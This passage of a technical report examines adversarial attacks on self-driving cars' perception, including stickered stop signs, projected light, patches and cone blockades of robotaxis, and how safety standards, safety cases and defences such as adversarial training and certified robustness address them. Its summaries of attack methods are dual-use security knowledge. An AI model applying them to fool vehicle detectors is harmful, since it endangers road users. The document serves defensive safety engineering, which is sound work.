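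Police had photographs and video of the man and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers. Prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime, because the eggs did no damage, but officials were still investigating.

Tangermann (2026) writes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the cones kept the cars in place because the software treats cones as marking areas the cars must not enter. This is the journalist's explanation, and Waymo's published comments do not address it. The article also suggests that protesters use cones to block the cars' cameras, which is less plausible for cones standing on the road.

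If the main explanation is right, each car correctly detected a cone, and its planner followed a sensible rule about cones. In the earlier notation, f(x) = y throughout, so these were not adversarial examples. The man exploited the cars' caution, and a car with a perfectly accurate detector would have stopped in the same place.

Better perception therefore cannot prevent this kind of interference, and a rule to ignore unexpected cones would endanger road workers. The operator has to deal with the interference after the car has stopped. A remote agent can use the cameras to check that no roadworks are under way, but cannot remove another car parked across the lane. The operator can also send staff or give the recordings to the police. These responses are slow, but the delay is tolerable because the car has already stopped.

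Each incident stops one car, or a few, while someone stands in the street to do it. A person who can stop a robotaxi with a cone has little reason to compute a pattern that makes it brake for a false sign. Other people have set Waymo cars on fire or smashed them, as Stumpf notes, and this required no knowledge of machine learning either.

### The crash record

Press accounts of driverless cars' mishaps in 2026 point to causes other than attacks on perception or leave the cause open. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes a Waymo car that drove over an exploding firework with two passengers inside, two that boxed in a driver in California for nearly 50 minutes, and as many as five that blocked emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. DeGeurin attributes none of the three to an attack on perception.

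Neither these accounts nor the 2021 European study reports a confirmed crash caused by an adversarial example. This does not prove that no such crash has happened, and it is weaker evidence than a search of crash databases that found none would be.

Even a full search for attacks on driverless cars could miss one, because the evidence may look ordinary. Suppose a driverless car fails to stop at a junction and hits another vehicle. An investigator finds stickers on the stop sign, but they look like common vandalism and anyone can still read the sign. The car's list of detected objects contains no stop sign, but low sun or a dirty lens could also have caused the car to miss it.

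To find out whether stickers caused a car to miss a sign, investigators would need the car's own model from the company and the original camera frames. They would run the model on the frames as recorded, then again with the stickers edited out. If the model missed the sign only in the frames with stickers, the stickers probably caused the error. The test would not show whether the person who applied them meant to fool a car, which is part of what makes an input adversarial.

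An attack with a projector or an infrared lamp would leave even less evidence. The only trace may be in the camera frames, if the company kept them.

NHTSA advises makers to keep logs detailed enough to reveal an attack and help investigators reconstruct it, and to review those logs across vehicles for trends, as quoted in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*. For an attack on perception, such a log has to include raw sensor data, because a record of software commands and detected objects would show only that the car did not detect a sign.

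If investigators recognised one in ten crashes caused by adversarial examples, and ten such crashes had happened, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they had recognised none of them. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real one.

The absence of reports is some evidence that altered signs are not a common cause of serious robotaxi crashes. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf, and serious crashes attract close attention, so someone would probably have noticed by now if altered signs often caused them. The record is much less informative about rare attacks, and about cars that ran a stop sign when nobody was in the way.

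### Whether it is easier to take the sign down

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks: anyone who wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the most detailed version of Nick Frosst's argument about removing the sign. Putting a subtle pattern on the sign takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works against every detector, in any light and from any angle. People and the wind already knock signs over.

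The paper mainly criticizes research that allows an attacker only tiny changes to an image, and it does not dispute that models are easy to fool. It also argues that a self-driving car must be able to handle a junction whose stop sign is missing, since signs go missing even without an attack. A classifier that resists faint alterations but reads ordinary signs less well "does not seem obviously desirable".

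*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* partly concedes the usual reply, accepting that a less obvious attack may last longer and be easier to deny. How much longer it has to last depends on how often it works. Suppose a missing sign is replaced after R days and, until then, every driverless car without a map fails to stop. An altered sign fools a share p of the cars and stays up for A days. It causes more missed stops only if:

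p × A > R

If a road crew replaces a missing stop sign within a day, an altered sign that fools half the cars has to stay up for more than two days to cause more missed stops than the missing sign. An altered sign that fools a twentieth of the cars has to stay up for more than 20 days.

These two quantities are related. *SLAP* (2020), a study of attacks with a projector, points out that stickers affect every passing car, so passengers would become suspicious when car after car failed to stop. People may notice this even if they overlook the stickers. A pattern that works often is therefore likely to be removed sooner, while one that works occasionally could last for months. A projector avoids this problem because the attacker can turn it on only for a chosen car, but someone has to set up equipment within sight of the sign.

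The sceptics have the stronger case that such attacks are unlikely. Human drivers far outnumber driverless cars at most junctions, so removing a sign would probably cause more crashes overall than altering it to fool driverless cars. The people known to have interfered with robotaxis acted openly and used whatever was available. Protesters who post videos of themselves would gain nothing from an attack that nobody notices. Altering a sign makes more sense for someone who wants to harm one company's cars, spare other traffic and avoid blame. Such a person could exist, but the incidents in San Francisco and Denver did not involve one.

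The argument is less useful to a maker deciding what its car must withstand. A car that can handle a missing stop sign because its map lists one there can handle a hidden one in the same way, but the map does not protect it against signs that an attacker has added. An attacker could simply put up a stolen stop sign, but human drivers would stop for it too and might report it. A billboard design that only a detector classifies as a stop sign would stop driverless cars without giving anyone else a reason to complain.

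## How the threat enters a safety case

Manufacturers usually organise a safety case around published engineering standards, which describe the hazards to consider and the evidence to collect. An altered stop sign is hard to place within these standards because it involves both a perception error and an attack.

### Which standard covers a sticker

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken chip or an error in the brake software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could prevent it. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe if it does what its designers intended. A car that misreads a road sign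 because someone has put stickers on it has no fault in the sense ISO 26262 uses.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. In its model, a hazard needs both a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition that exposes it. For example, a detector might be weak at low contrast, and low sun might expose that weakness. Stickers could also be a triggering condition. ISO's list of causes includes poor robustness to variations in sensor input, which ISO considers particularly relevant to machine learning.

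The standard (ISO, 2022) excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, but it covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, so its scope may change.

ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard for cybersecurity threats to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles (ISO/SAE, 2021). Under this standard, a team defines the system it is analysing, including its boundary and surroundings. The team then lists what needs protection and how someone might attack it, and rates each attack by feasibility and impact. The standard calls this a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

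Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that the analysis of in-vehicle systems has to include attacks through a component's sensor. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can therefore cover an altered road sign, but only if the team treats correct perception as something to protect. A team that lists only computers, passwords and network links will miss the altered sign.

An overview in ISO 21448 assigns each cause of hazard to one or more standards. An altered sign could fit four of its entries.

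| Cause of hazard | Standards | Why an altered sign might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 | The model misreads a sign that people can read |
| Foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 | People are known to tamper with signs |
| Impact from the vehicle's surroundings | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others | The sign is part of the road |
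| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone altered the sign to fool the car |

How a sticker on a road sign enters the safety case can depend on why somebody put it there. If a band sticks an advertisement on a stop sign and a car misses the sign, the advertisement is a road condition and ISO 21448 applies. If an attacker designs a sticker that causes the same error, the problem can move to the security team because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, even though the camera records much the same picture. If the security team finds no intrusion, it may return the problem to the perception engineers, even though their standard excludes attacks.

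Two other documents deal with machine learning more directly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It leaves the hazard analysis to those standards, so it does not add back any attack that the analysis left out. It guides each maker in building an assurance argument for its own project, because ISO considered it impossible to set detailed requirements when the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast.

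Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare how these standards treat the weaknesses of neural networks. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. Its recommendations include robustness testing and redundancy.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, is more explicit about attacks. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the challenges of neural networks and requires makers to justify their safety claims rigorously. A maker that follows it should therefore have to address altered signs in its safety case, but must still make its own argument for how much robustness is enough.

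### A stop-sign requirement with no attacker in it

Hawkins (2025), a safety-case specialist at the University of York, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving, then uses the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking distance to derive requirements for the model. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of it, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

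Averaging over frames is reasonable when the misses are scattered across many signs, but it can hide a failure to detect one sign at all. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs, records the same number of frames of each, and misses one of the signs in all of its frames. The detector would still meet a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames, even though the car may have driven through a junction without stopping. A limit on misses during each approach would reveal this failure.

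The detector must also perform well in different levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, with up to half the sign obscured, and with damage ranging from none to severe. These conditions do not include deliberate attacks. Stickers covering a tenth of a sign fall within the range for obscuration, but images of signs behind branches and lorries will contain few, if any, of the sticker arrangements that an attacker would compute.

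Hawkins adds harder images for the final tests, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Experts choose these combinations because they have caused problems for human drivers or earlier automated systems. A well-made sticker attack causes no problems for human drivers, so experts would include it only if someone had already seen it fool a driving system.

The example does not cover every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. A maker could add attacks to the list of conditions but would have to do so deliberately, because the detector's requirements come from a vehicle analysis under the two safety standards, and the example has no step that uses the results of a TARA.

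### Ratings in place of rates

For ordinary hazards, a safety team can estimate the chance of missing a stop sign by adding up the contributions of different conditions:

P(miss) = Σ P(c) × P(miss | c)

Here c is a condition such as low sun, P(c) is the share of signs at which the car encounters that condition, and P(miss | c) is the chance that the car misses the sign when it does. If one sign in 100 has low sun behind it, and the car misses one in 1,000 of those, low sun adds one miss per 100,000 signs. A condition that always makes the car miss the sign adds almost no misses if it is rare enough.

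The sum is a good forecast only if conditions occur by chance and about as often as in the past. As in the earlier fleet example, an attacker can make a rare condition common at one junction. The chance of a miss there is then close to the highest P(miss | c) the attacker can find, whatever the average was.

To calculate a yearly rate, the team would also need to know how often people will attack. According to BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British specification (PAS 11281), the frequency of attacks changes with the number and type of attackers and the technology available to them. If the team guessed that frequency, the result would depend almost entirely on the guess.

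Attackers also undermine a common way of achieving a very low probability of failure. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, they fail together once in a million times. BSI warns that engineers cannot count on this independence if an attacker can reach both safeguards. For example, one attack placed false lidar points in line with a real car, so that the camera seemed to confirm them.

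A TARA assesses how difficult the attack would be, so it does not need a rate. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 scores the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment that an attacker needs. The team combines this feasibility rating with an impact rating to get a risk level, then decides whether to reduce or accept the risk.

Pavlitska and colleagues assess an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a model classify the vehicle as empty road. They rate its impact as high because it could cause a crash, and its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. The resulting risk is high, and they recommend training the model on adversarial examples and making it robust to physical changes. In a parallel analysis under ISO 26262, they give adversarial errors the worst rating for controllability because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. They acknowledge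 that the ratings are their own judgement and do not come from incident data.

A feasibility rating is easier to defend than an invented attack rate, but there is no agreed way to combine it with the risk figures for ordinary hazards in a safety case. Under ISO 21448, a maker can set a limit for acceptable risk, and ISO gives the example of one accident per given number of kilometres. A team can compare the risk from low sun with that limit, but it cannot add a "medium" rating for an attack to the total.

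The feasibility rating describes how hard an attack is, which is a poor guide to how often anyone will try it. Taking down a stop sign is easier than computing a sticker pattern, but few people do it to cause a crash. Two attacks that need the same skill and equipment can also have the same rating but cause very different amounts of harm, if one affects a single car and the other affects every car that passes for a month. The methods in ISO/SAE 21434 for rating feasibility are not interchangeable, so two competent teams could rate the same sticker differently.

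A planned companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to make such judgements easier to pass between companies. Wooderson (2025), of the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, described the draft in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* and expected publication in early 2026. The draft includes cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine the breadth and depth of a team's security work based on the attack's impact and the route it takes. It also includes targeted attack feasibility, which states how difficult an attack should be once defences are in place. A carmaker could use this to tell a camera supplier that the feasibility of a sticker attack must fall from medium to low.

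An assurance level describes the rigour of the work, so a team could work at the highest level and still produce a detector that misses many altered signs. A company may also do less rigorous work on defending against stickers than on securing the car's modem if it treats attacks that require someone at the roadside as less serious than attacks over the internet. According to Wooderson, exactly how the levels should determine what each company in a supply chain does is an open problem.

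### Joining safety and security

Security-informed safety means considering how security risks affect safety. BSI describes a safety case that leaves this out as "incomplete and unconvincing". Its code of practice, PAS 11281, makes recommendations and does not have the status of a full British Standard. Specialists at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote it with sponsorship from the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. It covers every level of automation and extends beyond the car to roadside equipment, repair shops and digital services.

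In a conventional safety analysis, engineers draw a boundary around a system and look for faults or accidents that could lead to a hazard. PAS 11281 adds outside threats that exploit a vulnerability. BSI expects these threats to rarely create new hazards and more often to change how likely an existing one is. They can also make a previously dismissed hazard plausible. For example, any sensible list of hazards already includes a missed stop sign, but an attacker who alters the sign makes that hazard likely at a chosen junction.

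The specification also recommends that safety and security specialists meet at set points in a project to compare concerns and agree on safeguards. The two groups may disagree about disclosure, because safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that others can act on it, while security engineers keep a vulnerability quiet until they have a fix. If a robotaxi company finds a sticker pattern that hides stop signs, a public warning would help other companies protect their cars but could also help someone copy the pattern.

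PAS 11281 suggests designing for attackers up to a stated capability, on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of using a frequency of attack. An attacker at level 5, such as a hostile state, can spend years of work on one system. Level 4 describes a well-organised criminal or terrorist group that can spend weeks, and lone hackers rank lower. A company might estimate the risk from attackers up to level 4 and plan how to recover from attacks by anyone more capable.

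Altered signs are hard to place on this scale because a skilled person might need weeks to compute a pattern that works, but anyone with a printer can put up a copy. BSI advises companies to revise their risk estimates when, for example, a new tool lets less capable people carry out an attack. Publishing a working pattern would have the same effect, possibly within a day.

The definitions in PAS 11281 also leave some doubt about whether to include altered signs. It defines an attack as an attempt to circumvent a security measure, and an ordinary stop sign has none. Its definition of security is broader and covers harm from any deliberate, hostile or malicious act. A team could therefore cite the definition of security to include altered signs, or the definition of attack to leave them out.

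The TIGARS project applied the specification to a real autonomous vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart that detected people and vehicles with a version of YOLO. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) assumed that an attacker would have expert knowledge of the system, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacking it.

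The team considered how each data flow between the cart's components could go wrong, a method safety engineers have long used. It then added malicious causes to the accidental ones. If no image arrived from the camera, for instance, the cause might be a hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens, and the cart might make a needless emergency stop. The team recommended checking that the camera was working and its image quality was good.

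Neither check would detect a stickered sign. To find it, a team has to apply the same method one step later and consider what happens if the list of detected objects is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues included the links between the learned components in their analysis. They concluded that PAS 11281 would be challenging for the industry, partly because developers of new vehicles tend to get the functions working first and add security later.

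### The building blocks of an argument

The TIGARS team organised its safety arguments as claims, arguments and evidence, as in the small stop-sign example earlier. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, list five building blocks that they and others had found in real safety cases:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The car is safe at stop signs" might become a limit on missed stops.
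- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as detecting the sign and braking for it.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent that is easier to test, such as a test car with the same software.
- Calculation derives a value in one claim from values in others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a result to a claim that it directly supports.

Substitution needs particular care with machine learning, because a model may react to differences that people consider irrelevant. To test the golf cart indoors, the TIGARS team put up a panel with a picture of the back of a car. The detector often classified the whole panel as a bed, which had not happened in the simulator, apparently because of the white space around the picture. A maker that tests altered signs on a track would also have to show that the results apply to a street.

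Later templates give more space to doubts about a safety case's claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which the British defence laboratory Dstl was to assess, uses "defeaters", which it describes as reasons why a claim might not hold. The maker responds to them by adding claims and evidence. The collection includes templates for safety monitors and for sensors that use machine learning, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). That paper traces newer templates for general AI systems back to this work on vehicles.

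The University of York has concentrated on the evidence for the learned model. It was a partner in HORIBA MIRA's report for the British transport department. The report divides that evidence into stages: setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and installing it in the vehicle. A manufacturer could complete every stage for ordinary conditions without considering an attack. A reviewer can add a defeater, such as "someone has altered the sign", to any claim and check whether the rest of the argument still supports it.

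### One junction, worked through

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to make such an argument for one junction, where a minor road with a stop sign meets a main road whose traffic does not stop. The company's Level 4 cars use the minor road 200 times a day, and their map lists the sign. The main claim is that an altered stop sign at this junction does not create an unreasonable risk.

The company first has to make the claim precise. It decides that "altered" covers stickers, paint and projected light that leave the sign readable to people, made by attackers no more capable than an organised criminal group. It defines "unreasonable" as more than 0.1 missed stops per attack. It sets the limit per attack because it cannot estimate how many attacks there will be. It counts missed stops rather than collisions because collisions also depend on traffic and on whether the car detects that traffic.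 The company then divides the claim into five parts.

| Part | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The car detects the altered sign while it can still stop at the line | Drives past signs with a specified set of alterations, scored by approach |
| Map | If the car does not detect the sign, it stops because the map lists it | A recent survey of the junction, and drives past covered and altered signs |
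| Monitoring | The company learns within hours that its cameras and map disagree | Records of earlier alerts, and trials that the staff do not expect |
| Safe response | A car with conflicting information stops without creating another danger | Braking tests with traffic behind, and records of how long cars wait for help |
| Updating | The company protects its other cars before the attack spreads | Times for past map changes, reroutings and software updates, and repeat tests of new software |

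The detection subclaim is also in doubt because the attacker may use an alteration outside the tested set. Robustness analysis of the model may extend the subclaim to some untested alterations, but a cautious company would assume that detection fails and check whether the other four subclaims are enough.

The map claim is easier to support because it does not depend on how the attacker hid the sign. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2019 that someone can defeat a detector simply by covering the sign. The company can test the claim by covering the sign completely with a cloth. If the car still stops at the line, it should also stop when stickers prevent detection.

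That test does not cover a sign that the car misreads. A covered sign gives the camera nothing to read, whereas in the earlier experiment a classifier labeled the stickered sign as a speed limit with high confidence. Because road authorities do sometimes replace signs, the planner may have a rule that lets a high-confidence camera reading override the map, and this rule would let the attack succeed. The company can require strong confirmation before a car ignores a mapped stop sign, since an unnecessary stop usually delays the car by only a few seconds. The car must also know its position to use the map, and the moving-mirror attack on lidar can disturb its position estimate.

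Monitoring may fail because disagreements between the map and what cars detect are common. Parked lorries and overgrown hedges also hide stop signs, so the company will probably wait for several disagreements before it sends an alert. An attacker who projects light onto the sign for only one car stays below that threshold. The car would then depend on the map, but the attack would affect far fewer cars than a sticker would.

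The main doubt about safe response is whether the car has enough time. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 35 mph, the software had 0.6 seconds between first recognising the sign and having to brake. If the car takes longer than that to resolve a disagreement, it may stop beyond the line. Bloomfield and colleagues warned that the centre of a junction could be a hazardous place to stop. The company can avoid this by having the car slow down for the mapped line from the start and drive on only if it resolves the disagreement.

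The company can reroute its cars within hours and ask the road authority to clean the sign, but retraining the model takes longer. The retrained model may also fail on stickers that the old one handled, so the company has to repeat the detection tests before it can use the results in the safety case again.

The five parts also depend on one another, which becomes a problem if the company reuses the argument for every stop sign in the city. Suppose an attack hides a sign from every car, and one stop sign in 1,000 is so new that the map does not list it. The company normally learns of a disagreement and deals with the sign within six hours, during which 50 cars pass. Multiplying the number of cars by the chance that the map fails gives:

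50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 missed stops per attack

This meets the company's limit of 0.1. But the monitoring works by comparing the camera with the map. If the map does not list the sign and the camera does not detect it, the two agree and the company receives no alert. Suppose it takes five days for a passenger or another driver to complain. By then 1,000 cars have missed the stop, and the average over all the city's stop signs is at least:

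1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 missed stop per attack

The result is 20 times the first estimate and 10 times the limit. A single gap in the map defeats both the map and the monitoring, so it is a common-cause failure. Some of the cars would expose a less effective attack by detecting a stop sign that the map did not list.

Even the corrected average assumes that attackers choose signs at random. Someone who looks for a newly installed sign and alters it before the company's cars have recorded it could cause all 1,000 missed stops with one attack.

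The company can respond to this defeater with another subclaim, that its cars avoid any junction where the signs have changed since the last map update. The evidence could be the road authority's notices of planned works and records showing that the company closed those junctions to its cars in time. This would deal with most new signs, but it would shrink the operational design domain. After a burst water main, a crew may put up a temporary stop sign before telling anyone, and at that junction the company would have to rely on the detection claim it had tried to do without.

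## Robustness evidence for the perception model

To show that a perception model would still work if someone altered a sign, the maker can test the model against known attacks and report how often it still detects the sign. The maker can also train the model on attacked images, or prove mathematically that no change within a defined set would alter its output.

Let Δ again be the set of changes an attacker can make. The model's worst-case accuracy is the share of images it gets right whichever change the attacker picks from Δ. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, but it must lie between two figures that people can obtain:

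proved accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack tried

A new attack can lower the figure on the right even if the model stays the same. The figure on the left is permanent for that model and Δ, but it may be too low to be useful.

### Tests against known attacks

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are computed patterns that an attacker places in the scene. It measured how well each of 11 detectors still found people when attacked with 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors scored an average of 31 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false detections. The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 77.

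An attacker would look for the weakest combination of patch and detector, so the lowest scores matter more than the averages. NutNet's lowest score was 56. Another defence, Zmask, averaged 57, but its lowest score was 6.

In the same comparison, the defence that located patches most precisely was not the one that best protected detections, so a maker that cites a high rate of finding patches offers only weak evidence that the car will detect the person. Speed also matters, and one of the more effective defences took about 30 seconds per image. The physical tests used printed patches at distances of up to 9 metres, which is much shorter than the braking distance of a car at 30 mph.

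### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes attacks part of the model's training. If θ stands for the model's internal numbers and J for the loss, the developer solves:

minimise over θ: 𝔼[ max over δ in Δ of J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside is the developer's. In each round, the training program uses the current model to attack a batch of images, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on them. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so the program takes a few gradient steps and uses the best change found. The finished model resists changes of that kind, but a more thorough search may still find one that fools it.

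Training on attacked images usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, because the model can no longer rely on cues that are normally informative but easy to alter. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a YOLO detector on attacked stop signs lowered its score on ordinary photographs from 0.562 to 0.539, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A small loss of accuracy on ordinary signs can matter because it affects every journey. In the earlier fleet example, the cars passed a million stop signs a day and missed one, and an altered sign added a hundred misses a day. Suppose adversarial training prevents all hundred but raises the ordinary rate to two in a million. The cars then miss one extra sign every day, so the training reduces the total only if altered signs are up on more than one day in a hundred.

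Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested several defences on two driving tasks: detecting stop signs with YOLOv8, and estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with openpilot's learned model. They altered recorded images and did not place physical attacks on a road.

The most damaging attack on the distance estimate was Auto-PGD, which takes many gradient steps. When the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, the attack made openpilot's model place it 34.45 metres too far away on average. Training on a mixture of four kinds of altered image cut the error to 5.84 metres, which is still large for a vehicle that close.

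Chen and colleagues also report that the mixed training made long-range estimates worse. Their evidence comes only from images with random noise, in which the retrained model placed vehicles 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close. Under the three deliberate attacks, the long-range error fell, for example from 8.49 to 1.47 metres under Auto-PGD. The random-noise result might be a real weakness or a fault in the experiment, and only repeating the experiment would show which.

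Training YOLOv8 on a single attack made it more vulnerable to a different one. Its score on images altered by the one-step gradient method fell from 73% to 41% after training on images altered by the method behind the 2017 stop-sign stickers. Training on a mixture of attacks instead raised the score to 89%.

Chen and colleagues also tried cleaning each image with a generative model before the driving software used it. This reduced the 34.45-metre error to 4.98 metres, slightly better than adversarial training, but took one to two seconds per image. A car at 35 mph travels 16 to 31 metres in that time. Adversarial training adds no delay while the car is driving.

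### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well in tests simply because the attacks were not designed to defeat it. If the defence first processes the image with a function h, an attacker who knows this solves:

maximise J(f(h(x + δ)), y) over δ in Δ

Older attacks are calculated without h, so a test that uses only older attacks measures how well the defence works against attackers who don't know it exists.

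One defence smooths parts of the image where pixel values change abruptly, since many adversarial patches look like coloured noise. In Wu and colleagues' tests on stop signs, it cut the success rate of a noisy patch from 73% to 52%. An attacker who knows only that the defence targets abrupt changes can use a patch with smooth textures instead. In the same tests, such a patch succeeded 38% of the time without the defence and 41% with it.

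Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed around existing defences could substantially bypass them, although defences that used complex or random models held up better.

Attack results can show that a test was too weak. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign tests, YOLOv8 scored 95% under Auto-PGD but only 70% under random noise. A thorough search for harmful changes should do at least as much damage as noise, so the 95% is poor evidence of how YOLOv8 would perform against a capable attacker. Chen and colleagues note the surprising result and suggest that the high score left the defences little room to improve it.

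### A detector that changes with every frame

AdROD is designed to keep attackers from targeting a single fixed detector. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to a standard detector, producing up to ten variants for each camera frame. The software uses the same numbers to shuffle pixels within small blocks of the image before each variant processes it. A patch that hides a sign from one variant may therefore fail against another.

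Wu and colleagues trained the system only on ordinary images and built two versions. AdROD-I runs all ten variants on every frame. It keeps their confident detections and some doubtful ones on which the variants disagree most, because a patch seldom suppresses detections equally in every variant. AdROD-II saves computing time by starting the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames.

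The table gives the share of images in which digitally added patches succeeded. The middle column is for a detector adversarially trained on stop signs.

| Object and patch | No defence | Adversarial training | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 2018 sticker method | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Stop sign, Wang and colleagues' redesigned patch | 73% | 19% | 20% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69% | 68% | 17% |
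| Traffic light, wide patch | 73% | 48% | 20% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91% | 61% | 25% |

Adversarial training worked slightly better for the object it covered, but it barely helped for people. A maker could probably improve that result by also training on attacks involving people, but would still have to anticipate each kind of attack.

On a private road, a camera approached a stop sign carrying the redesigned patch. Between 8 and 4 metres away, the patch fooled the unprotected detector in every frame. Over the whole approach, it succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. It succeeded much more often in a vehicle security challenge run by others, which used a wider-angle camera on a car travelling at 20 km/h. There, the rates were 22 to 31% for AdROD-I and about 34% for AdROD-II, while the unprotected detector failed in more than 70%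 of frames.

Wu and colleagues then connected the detectors to a simulated car. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. Neither AdROD-I nor AdROD-II missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed none, while AdROD-II occasionally missed one because it had too few frames to establish a track before the sign disappeared. With the unprotected detector, the car missed more than half its stops at 40 km/h in one of the lighting settings.

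These results are unusually relevant because they include missed stops as well as missed frames. But 40 km/h (25 mph) is a low speed, and in Wang and colleagues' simulation the redesigned patch caused far more missed stops at higher speeds.

AdROD-I also needs a lot of computing power. On a computer designed for vehicles, it processed 5.4 frames a second, compared with 20 in the main simulation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the simulation at lower frame rates, AdROD-I still missed no stops at 40 km/h, but AdROD-II did worse at 5 to 10 frames a second.

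In tests of attackers who knew how AdROD worked but could not predict its random numbers, the best attack succeeded in 25.7% of images, up from 19.5% for an attacker who ignored the defence. When the attacker had full knowledge and optimised the patch against ten variants at once, the rate fell to 16.9%. That patch also fooled the unprotected detector only 23% of the time.

Wu and colleagues explain that a patch is harder to find when it must work against more variants. But an attacker with more information can always use the simpler patch, so extra knowledge should never weaken the best available attack. The lower rate therefore suggests that the search stopped well short of the best patch. A maker could treat 25.7% as the minimum an informed attacker can achieve, but not as the maximum.

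AdROD is also limited to defending against attacks that hide objects and against inaccurate detection of real objects. Preventing a detector from mistaking a billboard for a stop sign requires a different defence.

### Guarantees around one image

A proof can cover every change in a defined set, including changes nobody has tried. The most common property to prove is pointwise robustness. A model f is pointwise robust at an image x, within a distance η, if:

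f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ η

Here d measures the distance between two images. A common choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). The property requires the model's output to be stable, not correct. A model that labelled every image a stop sign would be robust at every point, so a proof is useful only if the model also classifies the original image correctly.

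Formal verification proves robustness by mathematical analysis of the network. Exact methods either find a counterexample or show that none exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 nobody had shown that these methods could handle more than moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods calculate outer limits on each layer's output. They can handle larger networks, but sometimes fail to certify an image at which the model is in fact robust.

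Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and classifies them all. The smoothed model g then gives the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change smaller than the certified radius:

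R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

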